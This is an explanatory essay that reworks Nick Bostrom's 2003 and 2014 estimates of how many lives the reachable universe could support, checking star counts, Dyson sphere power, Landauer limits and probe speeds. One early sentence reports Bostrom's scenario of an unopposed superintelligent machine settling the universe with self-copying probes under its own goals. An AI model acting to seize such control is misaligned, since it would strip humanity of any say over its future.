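# Nick Bostrom's cosmic endowment estimates and their reliance on Dyson spheres

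## The two estimates, step by step

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could reach and use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has twice estimated how many human lives this endowment could support, first in the paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and then in a boxed passage of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The second estimate, which is better known, is at least 10^58 human lives, nearly all of them simulated on computers powered by starlight.

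Pablo and Leo (2021), two editors of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, compare Bostrom's figures with a future in which nobody leaves Earth. If the population stays near its present size for another billion years and people live to a hundred, the planet will host about 10^16 people (nearer 10^17, at today's eight billion). Bostrom's total is more than 10^40 times larger.

Bostrom counted potential lives for a different reason each time. The 2003 paper estimates how many are lost with each century that starlight goes unused, so its answer is a rate. The 2014 box gives a total, to show how much would be at stake if nothing on Earth could oppose a superintelligent machine. In the same chapter, Bostrom argues that such a machine could send out self-copying probes and settle much of the reachable universe, and that its goals would then determine what happened to everything the probes found.

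Bostrom uses the same method for both estimates. He counts the stars, multiplies by the computation each star could power, and divides by the computation one mind needs.

### Starlight, waste heat and emulated brains

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 while looking for a way to find aliens. He reasoned that a civilization that used all of its star's light would still have to shed the heat, so astronomers should search for dark objects that glow in the infrared. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he used our solar system as his model. Jupiter has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 grams, and taking it apart would use 10^44 ergs, the Sun's output over 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would form a layer two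 or three metres thick. Its inner side would receive the Sun's whole output of 4 × 10^33 ergs per second, or 4 × 10^26 watts.

Dyson wrote of a "shell" and an "artificial biosphere", and science-fiction writers took him to mean a rigid ball with aliens living on it. He regretted this misreading in an interview for Web of Stories. In a remark that Armagh Planetarium quotes, he called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible" and said he had pictured a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits. Wright's *Dyson spheres* (2020) explains that a one-piece sphere would be unstable under gravity and radiation pressure, and that it would buckle. Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't require a rigid shell, because a swarm can also collect the light.

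The Matrioshka brain is a proposal to use the power for computation. Robert Bradbury, who developed the idea around the turn of the century, imagined a computer made of nested Dyson spheres, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. The design is named after Russian nesting dolls.

Physics also sets a price on computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. This minimum is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it works out as

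1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the computer's temperature, so a colder computer needs less. A reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle avoid this energy use altogether. Bostrom mentions in a note that the foundations of Landauer's principle, which sets this minimum, are still somewhat disputed.

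Finally, both of Bostrom's headline figures count each emulated lifetime as one human life. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its mind. To meet Bostrom's test, the simulation must be able to do a substantial fraction of the intellectual work that the original brain could, and as a rule of thumb it must be able to express coherent verbal thoughts or learn to do so. A simulation that only showed lifelike patterns of brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep, would fail.

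### 2003: the price of a century's delay

Bostrom began from somebody else's number. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, had asked how many lives humanity forgoes if it waits a century before colonizing the Virgo Supercluster, the great collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. Ćirković, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), worked from entropy. Stars turn concentrated energy into scattered light, and once the light has scattered nobody can compute with it. Ćirković took the supercluster to be as bright as 10^12 Suns and supposed computers as cold as the background radiation of space, 2.7 kelvin. On those terms a century of starlight is worth 5 × 10^70 bits. He assumed that a civilization could put a tenth of this to use and that one human being amounts to 10^23 bits:

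5 × 10^70 × 0.1 ÷ 10^23 = 5 × 10^46 lives per century.

He thought this was conservative because he had left out the entropy that black holes produce and the extra risk of extinction that a civilization faces while it stays small.

Bostrom cited the result as 10^46 but declined to use it. He objected that the estimate assumed all the lost entropy could have been put to productive use, which no known technology comes close to achieving. He considered this assumption too generous for a lower bound. The objection is a little unfair to Ćirković, who explicitly assumed a tenth, but Ćirković did not name a machine that could do the work.

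The divisor has a worse problem, which Bostrom did not raise. Ćirković took his 10^23 bits from Dyson's 1979 paper on life in the far future, where it is the entropy a human body gives off in about one second of awareness. A hundred years contain 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so a life of that length would produce about 3 × 10^32 bits. Using that figure as the divisor lowers the loss to roughly 1.6 × 10^37 lives per century, which is within a factor of ten of the answer Bostrom reached by his own method.

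Bostrom based his estimates only on technology that somebody had already outlined. He did the same in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, also from 2003, where he argued that we can set lower bounds on future computing with much more confidence if we assume only mechanisms that are already understood.

He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster at 10^13, as a rough approximation.

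For each star, Bostrom allowed 10^42 operations per second, a figure he took from Bradbury. In the simulation paper he attributes it to a computer with about the mass of a large planet, and in *Astronomical Waste* he applies it to a star together with a planet-sized computing structure. In both papers the figure is the output of one very large machine, and he doesn't claim that the machine uses all the star's light. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, instead associates the same figure with the energy from surrounding a star with solar panels.

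Bostrom allowed 10^17 operations per second for each mind. The simulation paper gives the estimates then available. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had scaled up from a piece of the retina whose function was well understood and arrived at 10^14 for the entire brain. Bostrom had multiplied the number of synapses by how often they fire, which gave 10^16 to 10^17. He chose the top of that range, and he thought that simulating enough of an environment for the minds to live in would add little to the total.

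One star can then run 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 minds, and the supercluster can run

10^13 stars × 10^25 minds per star = 10^38 minds at the same time.

If each of them lives for a hundred years, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. Dividing by the 3.2 × 10^9 seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Bostrom also gives a biological version of the estimate for readers who do not accept that a simulated person is a person. If an average star could sustain 10^10 biological people, somewhat more than Earth holds now, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and the loss would be about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) lives per second. The division gives 3 × 10^13, which he has again rounded up. He says the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes, only that they are huge.

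### 2014: everything within reach

Eleven years later, in the box in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted all the stars a civilization could ever reach, rather than only those in the supercluster. That number is limited because the universe's expansion is speeding up, so distant galaxies are passing permanently out of reach. He supposes that a mature civilization sends out self-copying probes, which could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light, or about 2 × 10^20 at 99% of the speed of light. Both counts depend on cosmological inputs that are open to question, but Bostrom regards them as close to upper bounds on what our descendants could acquire, given physics as we know it.

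He starts with people of flesh and blood. One star in ten, he assumes, has a planet that is habitable or could be made so. His note on this cites a prediction that a third of Sun-like stars, in a fairly broad sense of the term, have a rocky planet at the right distance. Such stars make up 22.7% of those near us, which gives 7.6%, and planets around the more numerous red dwarfs might add to it. Each habitable planet houses a billion people for a billion years. At a century per life that is 10^9 × 10^7 = 10^16 lives per planet, and so

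2 × 10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^35 lives,

which Bostrom gives as around 10^35. The sum needs the faster probes. With the slower ones it yields 6 × 10^33.

Planets are an inefficient way to house people, since nearly all of their mass lies below the surface, where nobody lives. Bostrom judges that taking apart the uninhabitable ones and building new Earths from the material would add at least a couple of orders of magnitude to the total. O'Neill cylinders, which the American physicist Gerard K. O'Neill proposed in the 1970s, are hollow space habitats that spin so that the people inside feel something like gravity. They would add many more orders of magnitude, raising the total to perhaps 10^43, though Bostrom shows no working for this figure. If the habitats lasted for the 10^18 seconds that he later allows for starlight, it would mean about 1.6 × 10^14 people around each star at any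 one time, or about twenty thousand times the present population of Earth.

Then he turns to digital minds, and here the Dyson sphere enters the calculation by name. Around a star like the Sun it would deliver 10^26 watts. Bostrom assumes ordinary, irreversible computing at 300 kelvin on tiny mechanical parts, which he thinks could come close to the Landauer limit. Dividing the power by the cost of a bit gives

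10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^−21) = 3.5 × 10^46 bit erasures per second,

or roughly 10^47. (The Sun's real output is nearer 4 × 10^26 watts, which brings the answer to 1.4 × 10^47, so the roundings cancel.) An "operation" in this estimate is therefore the erasure of a single bit.

Bostrom's later estimate is much less cautious than his 2003 one. In 2003 he rejected Ćirković's approach, whose assumptions imply about 1.6 × 10^48 bits per second for every Sun's worth of light, because no known technology could support it. His own later figure for a star is within a factor of about sixteen of that. He could cite designs, above all the nanomechanical computers that the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed in 1992, but Drexler's work was already in print when Bostrom wrote the 2003 paper.

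The rest is multiplication. Across all the reachable stars,

2 × 10^20 × 10^47 = 2 × 10^67 operations per second,

which Bostrom writes as about 10^67. A typical star keeps its brightness for some 10^18 seconds, or 32 billion years, so the endowment could pay for at least 10^85 operations in all. Bostrom offers a comparison for readers who have no feeling for such a number: simulating every nerve signal in the history of life on Earth might take between 10^31 and 10^44.

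For one emulation he now allows 10^18 operations per second, ten times the 2003 figure. This is a count of steps in a brain simulation, and whether one such step costs only one bit erasure is doubtful. A hundred years of it takes some 10^27 operations (3 × 10^27, more exactly). So

10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 lives.

Bostrom calls this a minimum for three reasons. Reversible computers would do more computation per joule, as would colder ones if a civilization waited for the universe to cool before running them. A civilization might also be able to use energy sources besides starlight, such as dark matter. He adds that a fuller analysis would have to account for the kind of computation wanted, because a civilization would be quite limited in how many steps it can run one after another and how many bits it can store.

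The star count, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the calculation uses the higher of Bostrom's two values, which he himself describes as near the maximum. If probes travel at half the speed of light, the same calculation gives 6 × 10^56 lives, so "at least 10^58" holds only for a civilization that travels at very nearly the speed of light and reaches almost every star it could.

His total assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilizations, since any that exist may already have taken some of those stars. A note to the same chapter adds the assumption that we are not living in a computer simulation.

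### What changed between the two

Bostrom does not say how many minds would run at once in the 2014 version, but his figures imply 10^49 (10^67 ÷ 10^18). The comparable figure from 2003 is 10^38.

| | *Astronomical Waste* (2003) | *Superintelligence* (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Virgo Supercluster | All that probes can reach at 99% of light speed |
| Stars | 10^13 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42, from Bradbury | 10^47, from the Landauer limit at 300 K |
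| Operations per second per mind | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Minds running at once | 10^38 | 10^49 (implied) |
| Time counted | One century | 10^18 seconds |
| Emulated lives | 10^38 lost per century of delay | At least 10^58 in total |
| Biological lives | 10^23 people at once | 10^35 on planets, 10^43 in O'Neill cylinders |

The two estimates differ by twenty orders of magnitude. More than eight of these arise because the 2003 figure covers one century, while the later one covers 10^18 seconds of starlight, or about 3 × 10^8 centuries. Over that longer period, the 2003 inputs would give 3 × 10^46 lives. The larger territory adds another seven orders of magnitude. Replacing Bradbury's machine with the Landauer limit adds five, though part of that gain may only reflect a change in what Bostrom counts as an operation. The later estimate also assumes that each emulation needs more computation, which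 subtracts one.

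## How many stars could be reached

Bostrom's 2014 star count depends on how far a civilization can travel before cosmic expansion puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. That expansion is accelerating, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills space. In ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy stays constant, and in the long run the distances between galaxy clusters double every 12 billion years.

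A traveller in such a universe could fly forever and still pass only a finite number of galaxies. Once distances double every 12 billion years, a ray of light crosses half as much of a galaxy map drawn to today's scale in each 12-billion-year period as it did in the one before. The sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never exceeds one, so even light can cross only a limited part of the map.

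In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the upper limit on how many galaxies we could reach. Light that leaves Earth today can reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those we can observe. This region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. Waiting a million years to set out would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put 20% out of reach. After about 150 billion years, we could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies (including ours) that gravity holds together.

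Ord explains that a ship that keeps up a constant fraction of light speed can cover that fraction of the distance light could, and that the number of galaxies within reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction. At a tenth of light speed, a civilization could reach a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed.

### Launching probes and stopping them

Bostrom's two speeds, 50% and 99% of light speed, also appear in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper on the Fermi paradox by his Oxford colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The paradox is that intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere, yet we see no sign of it. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that the puzzle is worse than people think, because a civilization that can cross its own galaxy can also reach others.

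"Eternity in Six Hours" proposes a self-copying machine with a mass of 30 grams. The acorn is a rough natural precedent, since it can weigh as little as a gram and grows into an oak, a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. The paper's upper limit for the machine's mass is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design. The machine would land on an asteroid or planet in a new galaxy, copy itself, and send the copies to the galaxy's other stars.

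A fixed launcher near the Sun, such as an electromagnetic gun powered by a Dyson sphere, would supply the initial speed, so the probe would need fuel to stop, but not to depart. Armstrong and Sandberg matched each launch speed to a type of rocket that could stop the probe. The last column gives how long a Dyson sphere would take to power all the launches.

| Launch speed | Rocket for stopping | Mass at launch | Greatest distance (parsecs) | Galaxies reached | Launch energy |
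|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 1.24 billion | 1.16 × 10^8 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 2.33 billion | 7.62 × 10^8 | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.09 billion | 4.13 × 10^9 | 2.3 hours |

(A parsec is 3.26 light years.) With 500-tonne machines, the time required rises from hours to centuries or millennia, up to 11,400 years for fusion, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

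The fastest case, 99% of light speed, depends on the most speculative rocket. To stop a 30-gram payload from that speed, a fusion probe would need a launch mass of more than a billion tonnes, and a fission probe would have to be heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider probes with no main rocket. The expansion of the universe gradually slows anything that coasts, so a probe aimed at one of the most distant galaxies might arrive with almost no speed left, though after a much longer journey. Magnetic sails might also help slow a probe, but the calculation leaves them out.

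Dust is the other weak point. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about 10^−12 kg would strike with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to survive is e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg get 31 for the longest journeys and allow 40. Because density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number needed from 31 to 31^10, or about 8 × 10^14 probes per galaxy. They concede that at this density even leaving the Local Group would be problematic. The slower probes need only two launches per galaxy.

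### Where Bostrom's star counts come from

Dividing Bostrom's stars by Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxies gives

6 × 10^18 ÷ 1.16 × 10^8 = 5.2 × 10^10 stars per galaxy at 50% of light speed, and

2 × 10^20 ÷ 4.13 × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^10 at 99%.

The two answers agree to within rounding, so Bostrom almost certainly took the galaxy counts from his colleagues and multiplied by 50 billion stars. His headline estimate therefore assumes antimatter rockets, or some other way to stop a probe at that speed. With the fission probes, his total drops to the 6 × 10^56 lives already mentioned, or to 2 × 10^56 if a lifetime's computation is 3 × 10^27 operations rather than the rounded 10^27. The fusion probes would reach about 3.8 × 10^19 stars, enough for 1.3 × 10^57 lives using the unrounded figure.

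Slower travel may reduce the number of reachable stars by less than this. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, losing speed. Ord points out that a civilization could break the trip into stages and accelerate again at each stop. At a steady 50% of light speed, it would reach 8.25 billion light years, or 2.53 billion parsecs, about twice as far as the coasting probe. This multiplies the number of stars by (2.53 ÷ 1.24)^3 = 8.5, to 5 × 10^19, a quarter of Bostrom's higher count instead of a thirty-third. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights because detours take time, but at half of light speed the extra distance seems to more than justify a few detours.

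Much slower probes could reach far fewer stars under any plan. According to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022), stars flung out of their galaxies at a tenth of light speed could coast for 260 million parsecs. A sphere of that radius holds only 1/3,900 of the volume that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a ship starting from Earth cannot escape the Milky Way.

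Nobody knows which speed is realistic, but an average over the possibilities depends mostly on the fast ones. If every speed up to that of light is equally likely, the expected share of the reachable galaxies is a quarter, or 5 billion of Ord's 20 billion, because the share at a fraction f of light speed is f^3, which averages 1/4 for f between 0 and 1. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, uses a similar figure of about 4 billion for a civilization that settles other galaxies.

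Bostrom's 50 billion stars per galaxy is low. *A Map of the Universe*, from which Armstrong and Sandberg took much of their cosmology, gives a conservative density of 5 × 10^9 stars per cubic megaparsec. At that density, the sphere reachable at 99% of light speed, with a volume of 2.9 × 10^11 cubic megaparsecs, contains 1.4 × 10^21 stars, seven times Bostrom's total. Ord gives between 10^21 and 10^23 stars for his somewhat larger sphere.

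The extra stars add proportionally less power, because most stars are dimmer than the Sun and Bostrom gives each of his the Sun's power. His total is 2 × 10^20 × 10^26 = 2 × 10^46 watts. Ord's estimate for all the starlight in the reachable universe is 4 × 10^46 watts, so the two agree within a factor of two.

Arrival times are a bigger problem. Bostrom credits every star with 32 billion years of use. Ord calculates that half of the reachable galaxies would take more than 30 billion years to reach, even at the speed of light. If all starlight ended 32 billion years from now, well over half of Bostrom's total would disappear. Much of that loss is avoided because small red dwarfs burn for trillions of years and new stars will keep forming.

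### Sharing the universe

All these figures assume that no other civilization wants the stars. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which many do. The model assumes that evolution must get through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilization. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as t^n, and the paper's middle estimate is n = 6. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so a curve this steep puts nearly all civilizations in the distant future and makes humans look strangely early.

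Their explanation is a deadline. "Grabby" civilizations expand until they meet one another, and no newcomers can arise in the space they have taken. Anyone who finds an empty sky must therefore have appeared before the space ran out. The model has three parameters:

- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of events in Earth's history.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, which Hanson and colleagues treat as a typical birth date for one.
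- Their speed comes from the fact that we see none. Slow expanders would loom large in our sky, while fast ones arrive soon after their light does, which leaves little time in which anyone could watch them coming. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they travel at more than half of light speed.

On these inputs, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each ends up with between 10^5 and 3 × 10^7 galaxies. Many of these are small galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg did not count, so volume makes a fairer comparison. At the model's density of 7 × 10^7 galaxies per cubic gigaparsec, the larger territory fills

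3 × 10^7 ÷ (7 × 10^7) = 0.43 cubic gigaparsecs,

while the fastest probes could otherwise reach 287. That is a share of about 1/700. The smaller territory is 1/200,000. Bostrom's 10^58 lives would shrink to between 5 × 10^52 and 1.5 × 10^55, and most of the time our neighbours would stop us long before cosmic expansion did.

The argument depends on humans being early. If there were fewer than three hard steps, and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years, our earliness is less puzzling and the case for a deadline is weaker. The speed estimate also depends on our being able to recognize alien territory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes this because expansion might be hard to see. Without the visibility argument, aliens could be expanding more slowly. That would leave us less room, because in Hanson's model halving the speed also halves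 the distance between civilizations, so each would get an eighth of the volume.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord argue that the universe could be empty apart from us. People usually reach the paradox by multiplying best guesses for each stage in how a civilization emerges, which hides how little anyone knows about some stages. Suppose life is equally likely to start easily, producing a million other civilizations, or to start so rarely that there are none. The expected number is half a million, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. After accounting for the real uncertainties, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord find it "not at all unlikely" that we are alone in the observable universe.

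Bostrom's assumption is therefore reasonable as one scenario, but it is a poor basis for the words "at least". It affects an average less, because with a 50% chance of an empty universe, the expected number of lives would still be about half of Bostrom's total.

### If dark energy is fading

Recent measurements have cast doubt on the limit. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to trace how fast the universe expanded at different times. Its results fit changing dark energy better than constant dark energy. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) puts the evidence at a weak 2 sigma from DESI data alone, and around 3 sigma when data from supernovae and the cosmic background radiation are included. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

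The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported further support for evolving dark energy from a catalogue of exploding stars. In August, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) described a new result that moved part of the evidence back towards ΛCDM. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model.

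What matters for travel is w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. A constant dark energy has w = −1. Ord shows that for any fixed value between −1 and −1/3 the number of reachable galaxies stays finite, while above −1/3 the limit disappears. The DESI fit has w rising over time. If a is the size of the universe relative to today, the fit is approximately

w = −0.7 − (1 − a) = a − 1.7,

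which passes −1/3 at a = 1.37, when distances are 37% greater than now. Dark energy then thins out, expansion slows, and light can eventually reach any galaxy.

The gain in reach would come slowly. The distance light covers, on today's scale, is the integral of c da ÷ (a²H), where H is the expansion rate. For this fit

H² = H₀² × [0.3 a^−3 + 0.7 a^2.1 e^(3(1 − a))],

and 1/H₀ is 14.4 billion years. Light leaving now would cover about 16.5 billion light years in the next 30 billion years, compared with 13 billion under ΛCDM, and so would reach twice as many galaxies. After 100 billion years it would have covered 35 billion light years instead of 16 billion and reached ten times as many.

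These numbers deserve limited confidence because the formula for w describes the past and may not predict the future. *ΛCDM* (2025) objects that, if the formula were literally true, we would be living at a very special time, just after dark energy suddenly appeared and then disappeared. Other models match the same history without the strange future. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, also mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. Civilizations would then face a deadline instead of being able to reach more stars.

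If a civilization leaves its galaxy, slow probes or expansionist neighbours could lower Bostrom's total by one to five orders of magnitude, and fading dark energy could raise it by about one order of magnitude over the next 100 billion years. A civilization that never left the Milky Way would have about 2.5 × 10^11 stars, which would lower the total by nine orders of magnitude, to about 10^49 lives.

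## How much of the total depends on Dyson spheres

Bostrom's total is proportional to the light a civilization collects from each star it reaches. He assumes that every star has a Dyson sphere around it and that each sphere performs 10^47 operations per second. An Earth-sized collector at Earth's distance from the Sun would catch one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so replacing each sphere with one such collector would lower the total by more than nine orders of magnitude.

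### From sunlight to bit erasures

Bostrom divides a star's power output by the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin. For the Sun's actual output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, this gives 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second for each sphere. But a sphere's temperature depends on its size. Over long periods it has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs, and a smaller sphere must be hotter to do this. Wright (2020) calculates that a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun would settle at 390 K. Temperature falls with the square root of distance, so a sphere at Bostrom's 300 K would have to be about 1.7 times as far out.

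The figure depends little on the sphere's temperature. Wright still gets about 10^47 at 390 K, after allowing for the 7% of sunlight that no engine could turn into work. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, get the same figure for a sphere at 290 K.

A colder sphere can do more computing per joule. The upper limit is 10^49 operations per second, at about 4 K, the temperature that light from other stars would maintain. But a sphere that cold would need a radius nearly 10,000 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Jupiter's material could cover that area only as a film tens of nanometres thick, which would weigh less than 0.8 grams per square metre, and sunlight tends to blow away anything lighter than that. At 0.8 grams per square metre, Jupiter's material would make a sphere at 71 K, which could do about four times as much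 computing as one at 300 K.

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) adds a factor of 4/3 to the earlier formula, because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the same heat flowing into a body at the same temperature. With this correction, the rate at 300 K is 1.7 × 10^47.

The later paper also finds that a Matrioshka brain would add little. The number of bits that starlight can erase depends on how much its entropy rises between the star's surface and the outermost shell, so any erasing done by an inner shell leaves that much less for the outer one. Nesting helps only when computers run far above the Landauer limit, because the number of operations then depends on energy and not on temperature, and outer shells can reuse the same energy. Five shells, cooling in steps from 1,000 K to 10 K, would extract 3.56 times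 the star's output as useful work, and an infinite number between those temperatures would extract 5.4 times. Bradbury's design therefore gains less than a factor of ten even under favourable conditions.

### Building one

To avoid buckling, a solid shell ten metres thick would have to be about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, the strongest known material. The star's gravity would also exert no net force on the shell, so a small push could eventually make it drift into the star.

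A swarm avoids both problems, but its collectors shade one another, which wastes some material. Collectors in random orbits with the same total area as the sphere catch 1 − e^−1, or 63%, of the light. Doubling the area raises this to 86%. Using a swarm instead of a perfect shell therefore reduces the energy captured by less than a factor of two.

Dismantling Jupiter, as in Dyson's model, would supply far more material than a thin swarm needs. Wright estimates that a layer one centimetre thick would take about one Earth mass at Earth's distance from the Sun, and about three Earth masses at the distance where the sphere cools to 300 K. Jupiter has a mass of 318 Earths. The project would break no known law of physics, but humanity has so far put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to block roughly 10^−19 of the Sun's light.

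### Stars unlike the Sun

Bostrom assumes 10^26 watts per star for 10^18 seconds, or 10^44 joules. The Sun, with an output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts and a lifetime of about ten billion years, will emit 1.2 × 10^44 joules. For a star like the Sun, his power figure is about four times too low and his lifetime three times too long, so the errors nearly cancel.

Most stars are red dwarfs, which are much dimmer. Scharf and Witkowski use an example with a tenth of the Sun's mass, 0.16 of its radius and half its surface temperature. A star's power varies as the square of its radius and the fourth power of its temperature, so this one has

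0.16² × 0.5⁴ = 0.0016

of the Sun's power, about 1/600.

Over a whole lifetime the gap is much smaller. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković assume in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that the energy a star emits over its life is proportional to its mass, so the red dwarf would emit a tenth as much as the Sun. The true figure may be higher, because the smallest red dwarfs mix their gas throughout and can burn nearly all their hydrogen, while the Sun burns mainly the hydrogen in its core.

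Sandberg and colleagues use 0.7 solar masses for a typical star, which gives about 8 × 10^43 joules, only a fifth less than Bostrom assumed. Treating every star as a Sun therefore has little effect on the estimated number of lives. It does affect their timing, because a civilization powered by red dwarfs would run fewer minds at once but keep running them for trillions of years. At the same temperature, a sphere around the example red dwarf would also need only 1/600 of the collecting area of one around the Sun.

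### The power one mind needs

Bostrom allows each emulation 10^18 operations per second, so a Dyson sphere can run 10^29 of them. Each would get about 4 milliwatts of the Sun's power. A human brain uses about 20 watts, five thousand times as much.

Part of this difference may be because the 10^47 figure counts bit erasures, while estimates for brain simulations usually count arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers. Scharf and Witkowski equate one arithmetic step to roughly 10^3 bit operations, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 32 × 32 of them. A star then supports at most 10^44 arithmetic steps per second. If Bostrom's 10^18 refers to arithmetic steps, his total falls to 10^55 lives.

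*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses only 10 erasures per step, which would give 10^57. Each step combines two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight bits, and the estimate allows a couple more for intermediate results. This is close to the least a circuit could erase. Bostrom assumes ordinary irreversible computing, in which most logic operations erase something, so the higher count suits his scenario better. With 8-bit numbers, Scharf and Witkowski's method would give 64 erasures per step.

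Present hardware is far from either figure. Davidson and colleagues estimated in February 2025 that chips could perform about 10^13 arithmetic steps per joule, and that the Landauer limit would allow 3 × 10^19, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 4.5 if each step erases 10^3 bits. If chips in 2026 are twice as efficient, the gap has narrowed by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that current chip technology could improve by a factor of about 200, so closing the rest of the gap would take a different technology.

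Living cells show that matter at ordinary temperatures can work much closer to the limit. In figures that Scharf and Witkowski cite, a cell uses 3.17 × 10^−19 joules to add an amino acid to a protein, about 26 times the theoretical minimum of 1.24 × 10^−20 joules for picking the right one.

The amount of computation a brain requires is also very uncertain. The estimates above range from Moravec's 10^14 operations per second to Bostrom's 10^18. Davidson and colleagues put all the learning in a human lifetime at 10^24 arithmetic steps, or about 10^15 per second over thirty years. Moravec's figure would raise Bostrom's total to 10^62. But matching a brain's abilities may take less computation than reproducing a particular brain. If an emulation had to model the chemistry inside each neuron, it could need far more than 10^18 operations per second, and each tenfold increase would cut the total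 by a factor of ten.

Power offers a way around this problem. At body temperature, 20 watts can pay for at most 20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^−21) = 6.7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, so a brain can't be erasing more than that. Giving each emulation 20 watts allows it nearly seven thousand times Bostrom's budget, and requires only that future computers use energy as well as brains do. On that basis one star supports

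3.8 × 10^26 ÷ 20 = 1.9 × 10^25 minds,

and over 10^18 seconds, or 3.2 × 10^8 centuries, all the stars support

1.9 × 10^25 × 2 × 10^20 × 3.2 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^54 lives.

This figure is more defensible than 10^58, but it is still not a strict minimum, because a computer might need more energy to imitate a neuron than the neuron itself uses. With early 2025 chips, an emulation needing 10^18 arithmetic steps per second would draw 100 kilowatts, and the total would be 2.4 × 10^50.

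### Removing one assumption at a time

The table changes Bostrom's assumptions one at a time, except in the last row. It keeps his 2 × 10^20 stars and 10^18 seconds, and does not address whether emulations would have experiences that matter morally.

| Change | Lives |
|---|---|
| None | 10^58 |
| Each arithmetic step erases 10^3 bits | 10^55 |
| Each mind uses 20 watts | 10^54 |
| Computers stay at 2025 efficiency | 2 × 10^50 |
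| One Earth-sized collector per star | 5 × 10^48 |
| No digital minds, space habitats | 10^43 |
| No digital minds, planets only | 10^35 |
| 20 watts per mind and one Earth-sized collector | 5 × 10^44 |

The Earth-sized collector is a pessimistic assumption, because a civilization could do better without building complete Dyson spheres. Catching 1% of the light would still give 10^56 lives. Moving the same collector to a tenth of Earth's distance would give it a hundred times as much light but make it about three times as hot, for a net gain of about thirtyfold.

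Bostrom's biological estimates don't depend on Dyson spheres. Earth receives 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or about 20 million watts for each of its roughly eight billion people. At that rate, the 1.6 × 10^14 people per star implied by his figure for O'Neill cylinders would use about 1/110,000 of the Sun's output. If habitats caught all the light, each star could support 1.8 × 10^19 people, and the total would reach about 10^48.

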